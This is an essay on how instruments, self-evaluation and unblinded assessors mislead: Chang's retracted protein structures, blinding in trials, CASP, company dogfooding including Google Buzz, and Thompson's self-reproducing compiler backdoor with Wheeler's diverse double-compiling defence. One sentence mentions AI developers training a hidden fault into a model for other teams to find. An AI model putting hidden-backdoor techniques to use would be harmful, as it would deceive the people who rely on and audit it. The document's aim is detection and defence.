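An instrument can also mislead a scientist who sees clearly. Geoffrey Chang, a biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, worked out the shapes of proteins in cell membranes. He got his post in 1999, at 28, and received a presidential award the next year, as Greg Miller reported in *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006). Several of Chang's best-known papers described bacterial proteins that pump substances out of the cell. Similar pumps help bacteria resist antibiotics and tumours resist chemotherapy, so many laboratories used his results.

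Chang used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of a protein, fire X-rays through it and record a pattern of spots. A computer combines the brightness of the spots with some additional information to make a three-dimensional map of the protein's electrons, and the researchers fit a model of the protein into the map.

A structure and its mirror image usually produce spots of the same brightness. To tell them apart, crystallographers can use heavy atoms in the crystal, which make certain pairs of spots slightly unequal. They work out the structure's handedness from which spot in each pair is brighter. A program in Chang's laboratory, which was not part of any standard software package, swapped the two spots in each pair. This reversed the sign of every difference and produced a mirror image of the correct map.

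The results still looked coherent because a mirror image preserves every distance. The protein's helices appeared in the map as long rods of the right length and the right distance apart. Helices in natural proteins coil to the right, so a sharp map would have revealed the mistake, but Chang's early maps were too blurred to show which way they coiled. His team fitted normal right-handed helices into the reversed map and got the overall structure badly wrong. Crystallographers also calculate how well a finished model matches the original X-ray data, but Chang and his colleagues later explained that their method, which fitted several copies of the model at once, had given reasonable values even for the wrong structures.

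*Retractions unsettle structural bio*, published in The Scientist, reports that Chang used the first structure, published in 2001, and the same software in four more studies up to 2005. The program made the same mistake in all five papers, though a reader might have taken the later ones as support for the first structure.

In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a sharper structure of a related bacterial pump. The two proteins should have had similar shapes, but the Swiss structure looked very different from Chang's. Chang went back to his data, found the sign error and retracted the five papers in December. The Swiss result exposed the error because the team had used their own crystals and not his program, although they had not set out to check his software.

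The mistake also harmed other scientists. The Scientist counted 729 citations of the retracted papers. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that some researchers had been unable to publish results that contradicted the structures, and that he knew of at least one who had been denied a grant for that reason. These researchers had evidence that something was wrong, and some crystallographers reportedly had suspicions too. But reviewers probably found it easier to believe that an obscure biochemical experiment had failed than that a celebrated structure was backwards.

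Blinding would have stopped Blondlot, but it would not have helped here, because an assistant who had never heard of Chang's theories would have run the program and got the same mirror image. The way to catch the error was to test the program on data from a protein whose structure was already known, preferably one that gave a sharp map, just as a thermometer can be checked in ice water. The test would probably have taken a few days.

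### Ranking one's own method first

Chang's program was a private tool, but many scientists publish software and want others to use it. They usually have to show that it outperforms existing programs, and they run the comparison themselves. In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 such papers, mainly in computational biology, and found none whose authors presented their own method as good but not the best.

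Some of this is to be expected even from honest researchers. People rarely write a paper about a program that turned out worse than the free one they already had, and editors may reject it if they do. So even if every comparison were fair, most published methods would beat the alternatives. Norel and her colleagues recognised this pressure, and pointed out that some journals require authors to compare their own method with others, which makes the authors "judge, jury and executioner".

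But they also found signs of selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures. When papers reported more than two, most methods failed to come first on all of them. If five equally good methods are scored on ten unrelated measures, each method has about an 89% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but an author who tries several and reports the most flattering can still claim the best performance without fabricating results.

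Authors can also favour their own method even when they don't choose how it is scored. They may run their program on settings they know work well and a rival's on its default settings. Or they may test their program on artificial data generated from the same assumptions they built into it. A method designed for bell-shaped errors, for example, will do well on simulated data with bell-shaped errors.

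The blog post *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011) describes a meeting where several speakers presented programs for matching short pieces of DNA to their place in a genome. Each speaker's results ranked their own program first and one called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best, which is sensible because none of the speakers had a reason to favor it. But this is only an anecdote, and the speakers might have chosen better settings for Bowtie than for other rival programs because it was popular and people knew how to use it.

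Gustavo Stolovitzky, one of Norel's co-authors, had already helped to set up DREAM, a series of contests in which organisers set the test and developers submit their answers. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) reports on the third round. Because of his role in DREAM, Stolovitzky had a stake in the idea that self-assessment was unreliable. The survey he wrote with Norel is itself a case of researchers collecting evidence for a solution they had helped to build, though readers can check it against the 57 papers.

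### A dispute about research groups

If researchers influence their own comparisons, studies from different groups should disagree even when they test the same methods. Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall looked for this in software defect prediction, where researchers try to identify which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. Researchers typically measure properties of the code, such as its length and how often programmers have changed it. They then use some of the data to train a classifier, an algorithm that labels each part of the program as probably faulty or probably sound, and test it on the rest.

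Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, combined 600 results from 42 studies and converted them to a common measure of accuracy. They then estimated how much of the variation was associated with the classifier, the dataset, the type of code measurements and the research group. The research group accounted for 31% of the variation, while the choice of classifier, which most of the studies were about, accounted for 1.3%. Shepperd and his colleagues recommended that researchers analyse data blind, report their methods more fully and work with other groups.

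Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn and colleagues objected in *Comments on "Researcher bias"* that a research group often works with the same few datasets and the same kinds of measurements. If one laboratory always studies an easy dataset and another always studies a hard one, the first will report better results, and the difference may appear in a statistical model as an effect of the researchers. When they reanalysed the data in a way that reduced the overlap between research groups and these choices, the group mattered less to the results than the type of measurements.

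Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) answered in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* that the critics had used only 21% of the original data. They applied the critics' approach to more of the data and found that the research group still mattered more than classifier type.

Both sides may be right, because they made different comparisons. The type of measurement could matter most, the research group less, and the classifier least. That ordering would weaken the 31% figure, but it would still be a problem for a field that spends so much effort comparing classifiers.

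The dispute also leaves open why the groups differed. "Bias" suggests that researchers pushed the results towards what they wanted, but some groups may have been better at tuning a classifier or cleaning up bad data. To find out, several groups would have to run the same classifiers on the same datasets without knowing which classifier the organisers favoured. Reanalysing existing papers cannot easily settle the question, because each group chose what to study.

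### How much blinding changes the result

Medicine has better data on whether assessors see what they hope to see. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows who received the new treatment. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found 21 such trials with usable results from 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required some judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how badly angina limited a patient.

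They compared the assessors using odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment succeeded. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. Knowing who had been treated exaggerated the benefit, making the assessors' odds ratio 36% lower on average than the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

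A few changed verdicts can cause an exaggeration of this size. In a hypothetical trial with 100 treated patients and 100 controls, a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated and 50 among the controls, for an odds ratio of 0.67. An assessor who knows which patients were treated agrees about everyone except ten treated patients, whom he counts as successes instead of failures. That leaves 30 failures among the treated, and the odds ratio falls to 0.43, which is 0.64 times the blinded figure, even though the two assessors agree on 95% of the patients. In the real trials, a median of 3% of the verdicts had to change to remove the bias.

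The assessors who knew which patients had been treated were lenient with both groups. They counted 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among the controls and 35% fewer among the treated patients. Somebody checking their work might find them slightly lenient and not realise that this affected the comparison.

A much larger study found something different. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials with and without blinding within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pooled trials of similar treatments and covered 1,153 trials in all. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), or practically no exaggeration. The study also found no clear average effect of blinding patients or medical staff, though some of those estimates were very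 uncertain.

Hróbjartsson was the senior author of this study too. He and his colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, and they published it although it did not fit his earlier work. They still advised researchers to use blinding where they can.

The two findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. In the 2012 study, the two assessors looked at the same patients, so almost nothing differed between them except whether they knew which treatment each patient had received. The 2020 study compared separate trials, which can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and her colleagues suggest that trials in ordinary clinics may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, because patients there are more varied and don't always take their pills. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.50 in specialist hospitals, where assessors are blinded, and 0.78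 in ordinary clinics, where they aren't. If the unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 36%, they will also report 0.50 (0.78 × 0.64), and blinding will seem to make no difference.

This explanation is possible but not fully convincing. Trials with blinded assessors also tended to be better run in other ways, and sloppy trials usually exaggerate benefits. A comparison between trials would therefore normally make blinding look more important than it is, as Moustgaard and her colleagues acknowledge.

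The choice of trials may explain some of the gap. Investigators who have patients assessed twice may be the ones who expect bias. The 2020 study could include only topics where some trials had used blinding and others had not, which left out fields where everyone considers blinding essential. Blinding also sometimes fails, and a trial still counts as blinded if the assessors guessed the treatment.

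The averages are also closer than they seem, because an exaggeration of between 4% and 14% lies within the uncertainty of both studies. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled the research on this question and found an average exaggeration of 14% when the same trial used both kinds of assessor. When they compared different trials, the average was 18%, but they had less confidence in this number because most of the underlying studies had serious weaknesses.

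So the typical effect is probably real but modest, but an average is not much use for deciding whether to trust a particular trial. The ratios in the 2012 study ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, partly because some trials were small, and Hróbjartsson and his colleagues warned against using their 36% as a standard correction. Some assessors don't care which treatment wins, but those who have spent years developing one of the treatments are likely to be much more biased than average.

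Laboratory scientists can be biased too. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that one analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis found effects about 40% larger when the people scoring the animals were not blinded. The analysis compared separate studies, so it has the same weakness as the 2020 research on patients.

### CASP and the unpublished answer

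Blinding the judge does not help if the people being tested already know the answers. Biologists had this problem in the early 1990s, when they were trying to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, its building blocks, without the slow work of crystallography. Many reported success on proteins whose shapes were already public. Even an honest researcher could adjust a program until it gave the right shape for those proteins, then find that it failed on new ones.

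In 1994 John Moult and others started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since. Laboratories that have recently solved a protein's structure, or are about to, agree to delay publishing it. The organisers give the protein's sequence to the contestants, who submit their predictions before the structure is published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structure. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the contest as double blind, since the contestants do not know the structures and the assessors do not know who made each prediction.

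One of the main scores, GDT, gives credit for predictions that are partly right. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains that the score is the average of these four percentages. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all within 8, the prediction scores 70. Contestants can't switch to a more favourable measure after seeing the results, whereas authors could in the papers that Norel surveyed.

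CASP showed which of several rival approaches worked. One successful method assembled a new protein from short fragments of known ones. Another found distant relatives of the protein whose structures were already available. Later, researchers made progress by looking for pairs of amino acids that had changed together during evolution, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. The contest also revealed problems that a developer advertising a new program has little reason to look for. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the introduction to the seventh round, lists finding the bottlenecks that hold the field back among CASP's main goals.

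The clearest result came in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, an AI system from the London company DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4. Researchers informally regarded about 90 as comparable to an experiment. The answers had not been public and people outside the company did the scoring, so other scientists had less reason to suspect that the system had seen the answers during training than if DeepMind had announced a score from its own tests. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* calls such advances impossible without CASP and the public archive of protein structures. The archive was certainly necessary, because DeepMind trained the system on it, but CASP was probably more important for convincing everyone else.

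The contest still depends on the experimental structures being right, and Chang's were wrong for five years. A perfect prediction of one of his proteins would have scored badly against his published structure. By 2020 the predictions were good enough for scientists to use them to check experimental results. The organisers gave AlphaFold's models to laboratories struggling with their own data, and the models helped them solve four structures and improve one they had already solved.

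The proteins in CASP are also not a random sample. They come from laboratories that chose to study them and were willing to wait before publishing, so a method's score may not apply to proteins that are hard to crystallise. Few fields have a regular supply of answers that somebody else is about to discover. Researchers in software defect prediction could perhaps hold a similar contest to predict which parts of a new program will need repairs over the next year. When nobody will find the answer independently, organisers can create one, as AI developers have done by training a hidden fault into a model and asking other teams to find it.

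## Companies that use their own software, 1980 to 2011

Software companies often test a product by making their own staff rely on it, without a score or an answer key. In February 1980 Mike Scott, the president of Apple Computer, announced that the company would stop buying and leasing typewriters. Apple sold a small computer, the Apple II, and a program called Apple Writer for typing documents on it. In *No More Typewriters*, Scott (1980) told staff that he wanted every typewriter gone by the start of 1981. Those who gave theirs up would get first priority on the company's new, faster machines.

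"Let's prove it inside before we try and convince our customers," he wrote. But in the same memo he ordered the removal of a rival word processor made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Apple's staff then had nothing else to type on, so their use of Apple Writer could not show customers that it was better than a typewriter.

This practice got its name later, in 1988, when Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for the company's networking software. Maritz wanted more people inside Microsoft to use the product. The phrase spread through the company, and in 2009 he joked that coining it was one of his only contributions to the industry.

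The origin of the phrase "eating your own dog food" seems uncertain. Harrison (2006), in *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, gives two possibilities. In television advertisements for Alpo dog food, the actor Lorne Greene fed it to his own dogs. Harrison dates these advertisements to the 1980s, but other accounts date them to the 1970s. Harrison had also heard that the president of Kal Kan, another pet food company, ate a can of its dog food at each annual shareholders' meeting. Both stories are about reassuring customers rather than finding faults, and eating the food would have told the president very little about whether dogs would like it.

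### Working inside Windows NT

Microsoft used dogfooding on a large scale to find faults in its Windows NT operating system during development. More than 200 programmers worked on NT in small teams. In February 1991 Dave Cutler, who led the project, insisted that they work on computers running NT itself.

The method depended on daily builds, which are complete copies of a program assembled from everyone's latest code. Suppose that on Monday afternoon a programmer changes how NT saves files. The change goes into the next build, and by Tuesday morning her colleagues are using it to save their own work. If it crashes, they have to stop working, and they will want to know who made the change.

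With so many people making changes, something was likely to break most days. If each of 200 programmers makes one change a day, and one change in 200 stops the system from working, the chance that a day's build is broken is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A team that assembled its code once a month would have to find about 20 such faults among 4,000 changes, with some faults hiding others, while a team that did so daily would usually have one or two to find among 200.

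Early versions of Windows NT crashed often. Programmers who broke the build found out quickly, and they became more careful because they were embarrassed and knew they were holding up their colleagues.

This kind of testing is good at finding faults that interrupt ordinary work. Crashes are hard to overlook, and slowness becomes irritating with repetition. A tester who opens one file may not mind waiting three extra seconds, but a programmer who opens 100 files a day loses five minutes.

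People also discover what a program cannot do when they try to finish a real job with it. *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001), a post by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his blog Joel on Software, describes his company's testing of CityDesk, a program for building websites. About three weeks before release, the company had carefully tested every menu command separately, but nobody had tried to do a job from beginning to end. Spolsky then took the program home and tried to build a simple site. In about two hours he found 45 bugs. Many were only inconveniences, but some stopped him until he fixed them.

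Spolsky also spent a whole day importing a single *New York Times* page, because he had to deal with about 65 links to 35 pictures by hand. He then wrote code that did the job in half a minute. Using CityDesk himself had shown him what was missing, but it took a colleague using the code on other websites to find about ten bugs in it. For example, it failed on pictures whose names contained question marks, which web addresses allow but file names do not.

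Some faults appear only when thousands of people use a product together. Microsoft moved its staff onto Exchange, its own email system, between 1993 and 1996. In 1997 it had an email storm, in which people replied to everyone on a huge mailing list and set off more replies. If 100 members of a 10,000-person list do this, the system has to deliver a million messages. Microsoft then improved Exchange's protection against lost messages, duplicates and server failures, and the system easily handled another storm in 2006.

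### Sharing the customers' discomfort

Spolsky had earlier worked at Juno, an email company where about 175 employees used Microsoft Outlook instead of Juno's own program. The president, one of the few people who used Juno at home, wanted it to show pop-up advertisements at six different points. After seeing all six himself, he suggested two might be enough. Spolsky thought the staff would have improved the program if they had been forced to use it, but he also complained that management would not give them the authority to fix it, which would have made dogfooding much less useful.

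In *Eating Your Own Dogfood*, Jon Hall, who writes as maddog, recalls that the managers in charge of DEC's version of the Unix operating system did their daily work on other systems. One manager admitted to hating Unix and said he stayed for the money.

Using a product can also make staff more willing to believe customers. Moskowitz describes a group developing another version of Unix where everyone had to run the latest build, including people who had not worked on it. When a customer reported a fault, the staff had usually run into it already. Moskowitz could not prove that the practice improved the software, and he warned that staff might still answer "It works for me", which he considered the worst possible response.

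In 1989 the computer scientist Donald Knuth went further, writing that the designer of a new system should also program it, be its first large-scale user and write its first manual. He believed he would never have thought of hundreds of improvements to TeX, his typesetting program, if he had left any of these jobs to someone else. Knuth was a particularly suitable tester because TeX was for people who wrote mathematical books, as he did.

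### Google Buzz

Google's employees were much less suitable testers for Google Buzz, a social network that the company added to its email service, Gmail, on 9 February 2010. New members of a social network normally have to find friends one by one, but Buzz automatically made them follow the people they emailed and chatted with most. VentureBeat lists auto-following first among the five main features that Todd Jackson, the product manager, presented at the launch.

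By default, a user's public profile listed the user's followers and the people they followed, so anyone who looked at it could learn whom the user emailed most. Users could tick a box to hide the lists, but many people found it hard to spot. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, later reported that Google had received thousands of complaints. The exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. A therapist who mainly used Gmail to arrange appointments could have published a list of her patients without realising it.

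Google tested Buzz on its more than 20,000 employees before the launch. Boulton (2010) reports in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* that Jackson admitted to the BBC that the company had not used its Trusted Tester programme, which lets employees' friends and relatives try products early. According to Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010), the team skipped the usual trials to launch quickly.

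Google tested Buzz on 20,000 of its own employees, who were not a random sample of users. If one person in a hundred had a contact whose exposure could cause harm, a random sample of that size would include about 200 of them. But if the employees tried Buzz mainly with their work accounts, the people they emailed most were probably one another, and their colleagues already knew where they worked. Testing Buzz on another 20,000 employees would have had the same problem, just as more well-fed volunteers could not have told Joseph Goldberger whether a germ caused pellagra in the malnourished.

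Lauren Weinstein, who runs a privacy mailing list, suggested a related explanation in PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010). Google's staff shared so much information with each other that they may have forgotten that most people keep the parts of their lives more separate. Weinstein called this speculation. SCOTXblog similarly guessed that auto-following did not feel intrusive inside Google because employees had never been given a choice about joining.

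Andrew McLaughlin's case supports the idea that circumstances mattered more than technical knowledge. McLaughlin had left Google for a job at the White House. According to eWeek's *Ex-Googler Falls Prey to Wonderful Privacy Flaw of Google Buzz*, his Buzz profile showed almost 30 Google employees, including lobbyists and lawyers, and a political blog asked whether he was consulting them about policy. The same list would have been unremarkable while he worked at Google. Activists had more to lose, and the Princeton post quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that the Iranian or Chinese government could use Buzz to discover their unknown connections.

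Google apologised four days after the launch in Jackson's *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* (2010), which announced that Buzz would only suggest people to follow. Jackson conceded in an interview that testing among employees had not been sufficient, according to GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010). Bradley Horowitz, the executive in charge, told Boulton that he had not predicted the reaction.

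Weinstein praised the speed of these changes and argued that companies which never risk a mistake will rarely invent anything. That is a reasonable defence of a clumsy menu, but Google could not undo the disclosure of a name that an ex-husband had already seen. Tens of millions of people had started using Buzz by the time of the apology. Those existing users also had to wait longer for a chance to review their lists. *Confirm your Buzz settings* (Jackson, 2010), Google's post asking them to do so, did not appear until April.

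Google may also have expected complaints and gone ahead anyway. A reader who commented on the Princeton post thought the company had too many smart people to miss such an obvious problem. He suspected it had wanted auto-following to fill the network with users and was prepared to withdraw it after a few days. Rebecca MacKinnon, who wrote the post and had dealt with Google through groups that promote free expression, thought it more likely that the Buzz team had never consulted the company's privacy specialists. Google's quick retreat fits both explanations. If the commenter was right, better testing would have made no difference, because Google already expected the complaints. An oversight seems more likely, although the main evidence for it comes from Google executives, who had good reason to prefer that explanation.

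### The settlement

A privacy group complained to the FTC a week after the launch, and in March 2011 Google agreed to settle the agency's charges. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that the company broke this promise by using Gmail contacts to build a social network. It also alleged that Google enrolled some people in parts of Buzz even after they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox", and that turning Buzz off did not remove them completely.

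Boulton (2011), in *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC*, reports that the settlement was not an admission that Google had broken the law, though Google executive Alma Whitten acknowledged that the launch had fallen short of the company's usual standards. According to the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), Google had to get users' express consent before sharing their information in ways that contradicted its earlier promises. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The FTC gave its final approval that October. Google separately agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a lawsuit by users, according to Consumer Watchdog.

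More dogfooding would probably not have revealed the broken promise, because an employee could use Buzz for months without thinking about Gmail's privacy policy. A lawyer who compared the policy with Buzz's design might have noticed the conflict quickly. The settlement provided an outside check on the privacy programme as a whole, but it did not require Google to try each new product on people outside the company.

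Google executives began to talk more about testing products on their own staff. The Next Web's *Google increasingly willing to eat its own dog food* (2010) attributed this to the troubles of Buzz and another product, Wave. But the staff had already tested Buzz, so its troubles were an odd reason to favor more staff testing.

### What other testers add

Programmers are good testers of tools for programmers, which helps AI companies whose staff write code with their own models. Jeff Atwood points out in Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* that they are worse at testing software for stockbrokers. He had worked on programs so specialised that he did not know what to type into them. He also worried that developers who use their own product will add complicated features that suit themselves. He advised having customers use the product before release, and sending developers to work on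 the help desk.

Employees may also use a product differently from customers without noticing. In 2008 Microsoft's chief information officer said that staff had always upgraded from an unfinished test version of the company's software. Customers normally upgraded from one finished version to the next, so staff had not tried the upgrade that existing customers would have to make. Staff may also stop reporting faults they have learned to work around.

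Loyalty is harder to deal with because it can look like good morale. Buytaert's *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* quotes Harrison's warning that engineers who use only their company's tools may not realise there is a better way of doing something. New employees who have seen a better way may feel pressure to agree that the company's approach is superior. Harrison remembered a manager boasting that nobody at his firm had read anything in years that was not marked confidential. Harrison could not tell whether dogfooding made companies arrogant or arrogant companies liked dogfooding. Either way, staff allowed to use rival products for some of their work could compare them with the company's own.

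Outside testers bring different habits and circumstances, but they can be unrepresentative too. Google's Trusted Testers all knew somebody at Google, and people who volunteer to try unfinished software tend to be enthusiasts. The Trusted Testers might still have caught the problem with Buzz, because they would have used their private accounts to email old friends, doctors and former partners.

A company can also release a product to a small, random share of its customers and wait before giving it to everyone else. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, a release to 10,000 people will harm about ten, compared with 10,000 in a release to ten million. A staged release limits the harm only if someone notices and reports it before the next stage, and a person whose contacts have become public may not find out for months. The first ten people are also harmed as badly as in a full release, so releasing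 in stages is a poor substitute for asking in advance who could get hurt.

The evidence for how many bugs dogfooding finds is mostly anecdotal. Spolsky counted 45 in two hours but did not compare this with two hours of testing by a customer, and people are more likely to write about sessions that find many bugs. A company could learn more by having staff and outsiders test the same version separately. If the staff find 40 bugs and the outsiders find 30, with 20 in common, the staff have found two-thirds of the outsiders' bugs. If they have also found two-thirds of all the bugs, the total is about 60, and about ten remain undiscovered. The total is higher if some bugs are hard for both groups to see.

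## Compilers that hide their own faults, 1984 to today

Microsoft's programmers found many of the faults in Windows NT because it crashed while they were working on it. A fault that interrupts nobody can last much longer, especially in a tool used to build other tools. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983 (Cox, 2023, *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*). The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains how a fault can disappear from a program's source code but remain in the working program, because the compiler keeps putting it back.

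### Why compilers compile themselves

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Checking a large executable by eye is impractical, so people who want to know what a program does usually read its source and assume the executable matches.

A compiler is also a program, and programmers often write it in the language it translates. Thompson's example was a C compiler written in C. To turn the source code of a new version into an executable, programmers need a C compiler that already works, and the obvious choice is the previous version. So version 4 compiles version 5, and version 5 compiles version 6. Operating systems start in a similar way. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how NixOS,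 a version of Linux, begins with about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler, and uses them to build their replacements.

Thompson gave a harmless example of how information can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source. C programmers write "\n" for a new line. Suppose they want to add "\v" for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing compiler has no rule for "\v", so they put the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it once. The new compiler can translate "\v", so the programmers can replace the 11 in the source with "\v" itself. Every later compiler then gets the number from the one before it.

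### A fault with no trace in the source

A compiler can keep a fault that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would accept a password he knew as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both into the new executable whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled this version once and then deleted both alterations from the source. The source looked clean, but compiling it with the corrupted compiler would produce another corrupted compiler.

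If a programmer reads every line of the login program's and compiler's source code, finds nothing wrong, and recompiles both to be safe, the recompilation puts the fault back. She and her colleagues could keep rereading the source and still find nothing.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could follow this rule, and his argument supports the narrower claim that inspecting source code with a compromised tool cannot show that the tool is sound, because the fault is in the tool and not in the source. Inspecting executables has the same problem if the tool that displays them is compromised. Wheeler (2005) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson also corrupted the program that showed executables in readable form, so that it would hide the alterations.

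Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea in 1974, in a security study for the US Air Force that Thompson had read but could no longer find. Thompson carried it out on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler wrote in 2005 that nobody ever detected the attack, but later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Because of a mistake by Thompson, the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed and tinkered with it until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what they had found. In 2023 Thompson sent the code to the programmer Russ Cox, who announced in *trusting trust code* that he had published it with notes.

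Well-documented attacks of this kind are rare. In a related case in 2015, app developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 apps. Unlike Thompson's fault, this code did not copy itself into new compilers, so the developers could remove it by rebuilding their apps with genuine tools. Malka and his colleagues have since shown that a self-copying fault does not need a compiler. They put one in a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, then built a complete NixOS installer from unaltered source. The build succeeded, and almost every program in the installer contained the fault.

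### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to expose such a fault. Wheeler developed the idea into a full procedure he called diverse double-compiling.

Suppose a company sells a compiler called Red. A customer has Red's executable, A, and its source code, S, and wants to know whether A contains anything that is not in S. The customer also has Blue, a compiler that other people wrote independently.

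The customer first uses A to compile S, which should produce an exact copy of A. If it doesn't, something in the process varies, and the customer has to find out why before going on. This step is a control and cannot show that A is uncorrupted, because a corrupted compiler will also reproduce itself.

Next, the customer compiles S with Blue to get a new executable, X. It should behave as A is supposed to, because both come from Red's source. But its bytes will differ from A's, just as two translators would produce different French versions of the same English manual.

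The customer then uses X to compile S again, which produces Y. If A has no hidden fault, A and X translate source code by the same rules, so they should produce the same output from S. Y should therefore be identical to A, and in the last step the customer compares them bit for bit. The customer never used A to make X or Y, so a fault hidden only in A cannot have reached Y.

The table shows three possible outcomes with invented sizes. A copy of A without the hidden fault has 1,000 bytes, and the fault adds 40. Blue produces longer executables than Red.

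| Situation | Size of A | A compiles S | Blue compiles S, giving X | X compiles S, giving Y | Y compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 | Match |
| A has a hidden fault | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,300 | 1,000 | Mismatch |
| A and Blue have the same hidden fault | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,352 | 1,040 | Match |

When A compiles S, the result is always the same size as A, so the customer can't use this test to tell whether A contains the fault. In the last row, Blue inserts the fault into X, X inserts it into Y, and the customer wrongly concludes that A is free of it.

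A match proves that S accurately describes A, as long as the procedure's assumptions hold. The customer must be able to obtain genuine copies of A and S and compare files reliably. Blue must be able to compile S and interpret it as Red's developers intended. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input and settings. Blue and the computer it runs on must not contain a fault that affects the compilation of S in the same way as the fault in A.

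A match does not show that the compiler is good, because any mistake or malicious instruction in the source will also be in the executable. But programmers can now find it by reading the source.

A mismatch proves that A contains something that is not in S or that one of the assumptions is false, but it does not prove sabotage. Wheeler first tried the procedure on a small compiler called tcc, with the larger compiler GCC as the second one, and the files did not match. He traced the difference to two ordinary bugs in tcc. It mishandled some conversions between small and large numbers, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without filling the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there. The first bug was on tcc's list of known problems, but Wheeler discovered this only after a long search. After he fixed both bugs, the files were identical.

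### Why the second compiler needs a different origin

Blue does not have to be a better compiler than Red. It can be slow, produce inefficient programs, or even contain malicious code aimed at something else. If a bug in Blue spoils X, the customer will usually get a mismatch and investigate. The danger is a fault that Blue and A share, which can produce a false match.

Wheeler recommends a second compiler with separately written code, preferably one never built with the suspect compiler. An old compiler is also useful, because it is unlikely to contain a fault aimed at a program that did not exist when it was written. An old version of the suspect compiler is a weaker choice, since both versions may descend from the same corrupted ancestor. Similarly, a Swiss team exposed Geoffrey Chang's reversed protein structures because it had not used his program.

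The customer can also choose the second compiler after an attacker has tampered with some of the options. Suppose 19 other compilers could compile S, and an attacker has put the same fault into two of them. A customer who picks one at random has an 11% chance (2/19) of choosing a corrupted one. If the customer repeats the test with another, the chance that both are corrupted is 0.6% (2/19 × 1/18). A mismatch in either test is enough to start an investigation.

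Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. The proof cannot guarantee that a particular pair of compilers is unrelated. The makers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building whole operating systems from source, compiled it with three versions of GCC on three versions of Linux and got identical copies. Wheeler praised this but thought it added only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common.

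### Reproducible builds

Most people download executables rather than compile software themselves. Even if the source is public, somebody could have tampered with the computer that compiled it. In a reproducible build, anyone who has the same source, instructions and tools can make an identical copy of the executable. Several people can then rebuild a program independently and compare their copies with the version that users download.

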